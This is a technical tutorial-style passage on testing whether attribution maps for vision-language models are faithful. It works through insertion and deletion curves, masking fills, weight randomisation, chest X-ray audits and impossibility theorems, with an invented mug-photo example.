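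The models also had to predict whether a missing input would change their answer. Across four tasks, the actual rate of change exceeded the predicted rate in 78 of 80 settings, and in the other two no answers changed. The size of the gap depends partly on the prompt. The original prompt included a sentence telling models that repeating their answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. Removing it raised the median predicted rate for two models on the film task from 10.3 to 32.0 per cent, but the predicted rates were still too low in most settings. The film task also counts any difference in the set of genres as a change, which makes changes more common.

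Boxes that a model draws therefore need the same check as a stand-in model's map, which is to cover them, ask the question again and compare the result with covering random regions of equal size. The follow-up questions should ask only for the answer, because asking for boxes can change it. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) describes a different test for models that use pieces of an image in their reasoning. GPT-4o judges whether the pieces support the answer, then tries to answer from them alone. This can show that the pieces contain enough evidence, but not that the original model used it.

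### Reasoning, resizing and refusals

A model with hidden reasoning may notice a grey rectangle on the desk, guess that it covers the mug mentioned earlier in the conversation and answer "red". Each request should therefore start a new conversation. Turning reasoning off makes the calls cheaper, but the map then applies to the model with reasoning off. Javadov and colleagues turned reasoning off for all ten models because some got stuck in loops and never reached an answer. When they turned it back on for two models, the overall pattern held.

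Random variation and unannounced model updates can both be mistaken for an effect of covering the photo. Sending the intact and covered photos in random order, rather than in two batches, spreads any change the vendor makes across both sets. Where the interface allows it, greedy decoding makes answers more repeatable, but it also hides any drop in an answer's probability that is too small to change the answer.

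Shrinking the photo to a size the vendor accepts before masking it keeps the vendor's resizing from blurring the mask. All the copies should have the same dimensions and file format. This is harder with *AnswerMap*, because its strips are long and thin and a vendor may scale them differently from a whole photo. However, the user doesn't need to know how the model cuts images into tiles, since the strips are cut from the photo itself.

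Masks can also cause refusals. A black box over a face may look like censorship, and the model may decline to discuss the person. Exact match counts this as a lost answer, and cosine similarity may drop the most for it, so the face would look like the key evidence for a question about the mug. It's safer to count refusals and "I can't tell" separately from changed answers, and to repeat the test with blur instead of a black box. If random masks of the same kind also produce refusals, the mask itself is probably the cause, rather than what it covers.

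## Testing whether an attribution map is faithful

Some faults in an attribution map take seconds to find, while others take thousands of forward passes. It makes sense to run the fastest tests first and stop at the first failure.

The tests that need the least compute check the arithmetic. For a plain gradient, a mismatch in the finite-difference check points to a bug. If the attributions add up to the wrong total, that points to too few steps in integrated gradients or a wrong rule in relevance propagation. Attention maps have no total to check. Methods that use random masks should give nearly the same top regions with a second random seed, and if they don't, they need more masks.

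The next step is to check whether the answer depends on the image at all. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), an audit of heat maps from medical VLMs, shows why this check is needed. One model, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer without the chest X-ray in 99.1 per cent of cases. Its attention maps were the only ones on the main dataset that correlated positively with the effects of hiding patches (0.137), but those effects were almost zero, so there was very little for the maps to match.

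### Randomising the weights

A faithful map should change when the model changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and compared the new map with the original. They tried randomising all the weights at once, randomising them cumulatively layer by layer, and randomising one layer at a time with the rest intact.

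A method fails if its maps hardly change. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports this failure for guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass. A map that mostly traces edges will outline the mug regardless of what the model has learned.

However, the result depends on how the test is set up. *Playing the network backward* (2026) avoids one popular similarity measure because earlier work found that such scores can stay high for reasons unrelated to the method, such as input structure that survives the randomisation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that guided backpropagation passed on constructed images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Passing is weak evidence of faithfulness, since a map of pure noise would also pass because it changes every time.

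Most of these experiments used image classifiers. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) included two vision transformers, on 32 images per run. The one change needed for a VLM is to keep the answer fixed, because a language model with random weights writes nonsense. One can teacher-force "red", randomise the language model from its last layer downwards and recompute the map at each stage, then restore it and randomise the encoder. If the mug's outline still appears when the language model is random, it comes from the encoder's features rather than from anything specific to the answer. Maps of two unrelated photos often share some pattern, such as a bright centre, so their correlation is a better baseline than zero.

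### Changing the question

This test needs no access to the weights. The tester keeps the same photo but asks for the colour of the notebook instead. The map for "blue" should now highlight the notebook. If it still highlights the mug, the method is probably showing what stands out in the photo. Attention rollout is especially likely to fail this test because most of what it computes at the visual tokens is the same for every question.

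A good second test is to ask a question unrelated to the photo, such as "What is the capital of France?" The scores should be close to zero everywhere before any rescaling.

Rewording the question without changing its meaning should leave the map roughly unchanged. But stability is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a model that ignores the image is very stable. Sadanandan and Behzadan report that fine-tuning MedGemma, Google's medical VLM, to give consistent answers to reworded questions was associated with less use of the image.

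### Random and centre-weighted maps

Any map's score needs to be compared with the scores of maps that contain no information about the model. A random map is the minimum baseline. A map that gets brighter towards the centre is harder to beat, because photographers tend to put the subject there. The nearest-to-centre rule in the PixelSHAP experiments is an object-level version of this centre baseline.

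The equivalent control for region tests is to move the region. On 637 X-rays, Sadanandan and Behzadan measured how much the most-attended tenth of the image overlapped with boxes that radiologists had drawn around the findings. The base version of MedGemma had an overlap score of 0.037. Shifting the boxes gave 0.042, and placing them at random far from the finding gave 0.052. The original score would be hard to interpret on its own, but comparing it with these controls shows that it is no better than chance.

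### Insertion and deletion

Insertion starts from the baseline image and restores regions in order of attribution. Deletion starts from the full photo and removes them in the same order. Each test plots the target score at every step and reports the area under the curve.

Suppose the photo has four regions of equal size: the mug, a red coaster, a blue notebook and the desk. The scores below are invented probabilities of "red", with black as the baseline. Map A ranks the mug first, then the coaster, the notebook and the desk. Map B swaps the mug and the coaster.

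| Regions restored or removed | Map A, insertion | Map A, deletion | Map B, insertion | Map B, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Area | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.34 |

The area counts the first and last values at half weight and divides by the number of steps. For map A's insertion curve, that is

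(0.025 + 0.80 + 0.90 + 0.90 + 0.45) / 4 = 0.77

Map A scores better on both tests. If the desk never matters and the other combinations score as they did in the EAGLE example, the average over all 24 possible orders is 0.52 for both insertion and deletion. Reversing Map A's order gives 0.23 for insertion and 0.77 for deletion. An insertion area of 0.67 is well above chance here, though it might look mediocre on a scale from 0 to 1, because no order can score above 0.77.

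The area also depends on how the answer is scored. *Saliency-R1* (2026), which tests maps for Qwen2.5-VL, rescales the average log-probability so that a blank image scores 0 and the original scores 1, and reports the result at 5, 15 and 30 per cent of the pixels. On that scale, the coaster alone (a probability of 0.40) scores 0.72, whereas rescaling the probability itself gives 0.41. For longer answers, Yuan and colleagues use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, while Chen and colleagues use the ordinary mean. If one token has a probability of 1 and another 0.01, the geometric mean is 0.10 and the ordinary mean is 0.505. Insertion scores from different papers are therefore rarely comparable, even for the same model and photos.

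### Black, blurred and inpainted regions

The choice of fill can change which region ranks first. The next table continues the invented example and shows how far the probability of "red" falls from 0.90 when one region is hidden.

| Region hidden | Black | Blurred | Inpainted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Coaster | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Notebook | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Desk | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

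Blurring ranks the coaster first because the blurred mug is still a large red smear, which preserves the model's answer, while the thin coaster blends into the wood. When the coaster is filled with black, the drop of 0.10 may have nothing to do with its redness, because a black patch beside the mug makes "black" a more likely answer. In this example, the inpainting model replaced the red mug with a white one and the coaster with bare wood. If it had painted another red mug, the mug's drop would have been close to zero. An inpainting test measures the effect of one particular replacement, so the edited images need to be inspected.

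Masked images also differ from the model's training data. When the score falls, the mask may have removed the evidence, or the model may just be bad at reading masked images. The problem is worst for insertion, because its first images are blank except for one fragment. One remedy in the classifier literature is to retrain the model on masked images, but retraining a VLM takes a lot of compute, and the user ends up testing a different model.

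A remedy that takes less compute is to also hide a control region of the same size, with the same fill, and compare the results. Sadanandan and Behzadan did this with CheXagent, a VLM specialised in chest X-rays. On one dataset, hiding the box radiologists had drawn lowered the model's margin for its answer by 0.57 more than hiding a random box did. The difference was 0.69 with blur instead of grey, so the effect didn't come from the grey patch. On another dataset the difference was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero.

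### When a method optimises the test

EAGLE builds its ranking to maximise a sum over every prefix of the ranking, where Sᵣ stands for the first r regions:

Σᵣ [p(Sᵣ) + 1 − p(all regions except Sᵣ)]

The first term traces the insertion curve, and the rest traces the inverted deletion curve. For the mug photo, the sum is 7.00 for map A and 6.15 for map B. Dividing the difference by the four steps gives 0.21, which is exactly map A's lead in insertion area minus deletion area. If the regions, fill and scoring are the same, EAGLE's objective and the test are therefore identical apart from a constant, and the greedy search falls short of a perfect score only where it makes a poor choice. As expected, the EAGLE developers' comparison with LLaVA-CAM shows that a search can find a better ordering than a gradient formula.

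Gu and colleagues regard this as an advantage, writing that search "directly optimizes quantities aligned with faithfulness". Search is the right approach if a user wants to know which regions restore the answer when the rest is blurred. But the score is less reliable as evidence of what the model relied on in the intact photo. Out of thousands of masked images, a search can pick one that works because of an accidental shape or an artifact of the fill, and it will score well again in a test that uses the same regions and fill.

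Testing a ranking under different conditions from those used to search for it removes much of this advantage. For example, the search can use blurred superpixels, and the test can use inpainted squares on a shifted grid and a reworded question. A ranking that reflects the photo's content should keep most of its lead. The same precaution applies to optimised masks and to vStream. The objection applies less to VTRACE's good insertion scores, because VTRACE never searches for a ranking that scores well.

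### Localisation and repair

Localisation tests compare the map with the known position of an object. In the pointing game, a map passes if its highest point falls inside the object's outline. Another measure is the share of the map's total weight inside the outline. This share has to be compared with the object's size, because a uniform map scores 7 per cent if the mug fills 7 per cent of the photo. Search methods such as EAGLE don't optimise either measure, so EAGLE's large lead over TAM in the pointing game on LLaVA-1.5 is better evidence for it than its insertion scores are.

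The repair test starts from a wrong answer. If a model answers that a red mug is orange, and the map for "orange" against "red" highlights a lamp, then covering the lamp should change the answer to "red" if the map is faithful, while covering other regions of the same size should not. Chen and colleagues report the average share of regions that must be removed to correct the answer, and the share of cases corrected by removing at most 10 per cent of the regions.

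Repair is not fully independent of the search, because TRACE searches for the same outcome that the test measures. Its yes-or-no questions may also be easy to answer correctly with most of the photo hidden. Repair is more convincing when it removes only a small region, especially if the question has several possible answers.

### Chest X-rays with a verified target

Localisation alone doesn't show whether the model used the marked object. In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore kept only cases in which they had checked whether it had.

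They took three sets of chest X-rays with expert-drawn boxes and asked "Is there evidence of [attribute] in the image?" about findings that were present, so the right answer was always yes. A case had to pass three filters:

1. The model answers correctly.
2. RadEdit, an image editor for X-rays, removes the finding from inside the boxes, and the model's answer flips.
3. RadEdit edits everything outside the boxes instead, once to remove the finding and once to remove any abnormality, and the answer stays the same both times.

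The six models were two sizes each of Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 and two versions of MedGemma. Each model answered 6,170 questions twice, once directly and once with step-by-step reasoning. Only 1,880 direct cases and 2,060 reasoning cases passed all the filters, about 5 per cent of the total. Wrong answers did not account for most of the exclusions. On ImaGenome, one of the three datasets, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 was right 85 per cent of the time, but only 3 per cent of the questions passed all the filters. For MedGemma-4B the figures were 58 and 20 per cent. An ordinary localisation test would also have scored maps against the experts' boxes in all the excluded cases.

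The researchers then ran eleven existing methods on the surviving cases. They turned each heat map into boxes by keeping roughly its top tenth, then compared these with the experts' boxes. The score is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two sets of boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The table gives average IoU in per cent for direct answers. MedFocus is the researchers' own method.

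| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Relevance propagation through attention | 5.7 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Asking the model for boxes | 8.2 | 2.5 | 7.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.7 | 9.4 | 13.1 |
| Best single attention head | 15.9 | 6.9 | 14.3 |
| RISE | 19.2 | 10.1 | 16.8 |
| Covering patches one at a time | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
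| Grad-CAM++ | 30.5 | 7.4 | 18.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Asking for region names, then segmenting | 37.6 | 8.3 | 21.8 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

Gradient-weighted attention is the best existing method on two of the datasets, but its other scores are those of a method that draws a box around nearly the whole image. It recovered 99.9 to 100 per cent of the experts' boxes, and the share of its own area that was correct almost equalled its IoU.

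Xiong and colleagues suspected that the fixed cut-off was unfair, so they tuned it for three methods on separate questions. Average scores rose from 13.2 to 26.4 for integrated gradients, from 14.0 to 25.3 for the attention head and from 20.4 to 25.8 for patch covering. The near-whole-image boxes average 26.3 when weighted by the number of cases, so by this measure all three tuned methods did about as well as marking almost the whole image. The original differences between the methods came largely from how the maps were turned into boxes.

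MedFocus blacks out one named region at a time, such as the left lung or the heart, or a pair such as both lungs. For each, it adds up the drops in log-probability over the tokens of the fixed answer, then picks the region with the largest total. It needs no backward pass and takes 1.65 seconds per case, compared with 7.6 for integrated gradients. In the reasoning cases, its IoU on ImaGenome was still 53.0, while Grad-CAM++'s fell from 30.5 to 23.7.

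Part of its lead comes from prior knowledge, since its eleven regions are those of ImaGenome, the dataset on which it does best. On VinDr-CXR, where the findings are often small, it scores 14.9, barely ahead of covering patches one at a time. The comparison also put the other perturbation methods at a disadvantage. RISE had only 64 masks instead of the usual thousands, and the patch-covering method used 8-by-8-pixel patches, which are tiny compared with a finding that fills half a lung.

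The study also found that MedFocus did better with black boxes than with inpainted healthy tissue (37.9 against 32.3). This is surprising because inpainting looks more natural and the filters relied on it. A control suggests that the boxes weren't simply confusing the models. Blacking out the chosen region left the original answer with an average probability of 0.22, compared with 0.57 for a box of the same size reflected through the centre of the image. The control isn't perfect, since the reflection of one lung usually lands on the other, which may also contain evidence.

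The filters show that the boxed region is necessary for the answer, but the model may have used other parts of the image as well, and a map that correctly includes them loses points. All the cases are also correct "yes" answers about one kind of image. Even so, this is the strongest evidence so far that common attribution methods can miss what a VLM relies on, because the target is something the models demonstrably used. The same procedure also works for other photos. The mug's outline is a fair target if the answer becomes "blue" when the mug is recoloured blue, and stays "red" when everything except the mug is changed.

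### A second audit with weaker controls

Sadanandan and Behzadan reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They hid each of 256 patches in turn, recorded the change in the model's margin, and compared these changes with the heat maps. For three versions of MedGemma, raw attention correlated slightly negatively with the effects of hiding patches (−0.05 to −0.17). Integrated gradients had correlations of −0.21 to −0.28 with the absolute size of these effects.

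Hiding one patch at a time is unreliable when a finding spans many patches, for the same reason that greying one of the mug's 40 patches changes nothing. The correlations also changed sign on a second dataset, where the correlation for attention was about +0.06. The most cautious interpretation is that the two kinds of map are nearly unrelated.

The audit included two ordinary X-ray classifiers to show that its tests could detect a good map, but they contrast less clearly with the VLMs than one would like. For one of them, a DenseNet, the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologists' outline in 37.5 per cent of cases, while gradient-weighted attention reached 44 to 51 per cent on MedGemma. In the insertion test, the DenseNet's map beat a random order by 0.024, and the researchers call effects of up to that size in the VLMs small. The DenseNet's lead was statistically significant,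 but it is small for a positive control.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, every input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

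An attribution that satisfies completeness does not always show whether a small increase in the input would raise or lower the output. For example, the single-input functions f = x and f = 4x − 3x² are both 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so with a baseline of 0, completeness forces the attribution at x = 1 to be 1 for both. But the slope there is 1 for the first function and −2 for the second, so a small increase in x raises the first and lowers the second.

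The theorem generalises this to any two ways the model might respond to small changes in one input. If the model could be any member of a sufficiently flexible class, and the baseline lies outside the range of those changes, then no rule based only on the attribution is guaranteed to tell the two responses apart better than random guessing. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough. The result doesn't apply to the plain gradient when the changes are small enough, because the gradient measures how the model responds to such changes.

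A guarantee covers the worst case, and attribution methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on real data by changing one input by up to 10 per cent of its range. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did too on images. But the image experiment changed single pixels, which hardly affect an answer, so we can't infer much from it about maps of whole objects.

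They respond to the theorem by stating the question precisely and then querying the model repeatedly. One forward pass with the mug replaced by black shows whether the answer stays the same, and no theorem about attributions rules out this test. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, draw the different lesson that every method contains assumptions about what a missing feature means and what to compare with, so a map is meaningful only alongside those assumptions.

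Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when some features are strongly correlated, no ranking can simultaneously reflect each model, stay the same when the model is retrained, and rank every feature. They mainly studied models of tabular data. Someone explaining one fixed VLM doesn't need stability under retraining, but a fine-grained ranking may not hold for the next version of the model. Neighbouring patches of the mug are highly correlated, so their order may well change. Scoring the mug as one region avoids the problem. The paper also wrongly describes the earlier theorem as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, even though integrated gradients has both.

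*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) points out that an explanation can be perfectly faithful and still tell the reader nothing beyond the prediction. For example, a map that marks the whole photo certainly includes whatever the model used, but it doesn't show which part that was.

### What to report with a map

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist for studies that use attributions, which covers choices such as the reference input and the kind of perturbation. For a VLM, the checklist also needs to include the model version, the wording of the answer and the type of access, because all three affect the result.

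The most useful additional check is to compare the map with one from a different kind of method, for instance by pairing integrated gradients from a black baseline and RISE with blurred masks. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods satisfying the standard axioms tend to produce similar attributions, so agreement between two of them is weak evidence. Perfect agreement is unrealistic, since Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. When two maps disagree about a region, the quickest way to settle it is to cover the region and measure how the score changes.

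This is what a full entry might look like for the mug photo, with invented results.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters, two-byte weights, with the download date |
| Access | Weights with automatic differentiation |
| Target | log p("red") − log p("orange") after "The mug is"; 2.42 for the photo |
| Baseline | Black image; the target is −0.30 there |
| Regions | 64 superpixels, with the mug covering five |
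| Queries | 50 steps of integrated gradients; 2,000 masks for RISE |
| Insertion and deletion | 0.74 and 0.28 with inpainted regions; a random order gives 0.52 for both |
| Tests failed or skipped | Weight randomisation not run |
| Agreement | Rank correlation of 0.61 between the two methods; both put the mug first |

For a closed model, the entry should also list the interface, the date of the calls, the reasoning setting, the number of repeated answers per image and the number of refusals.
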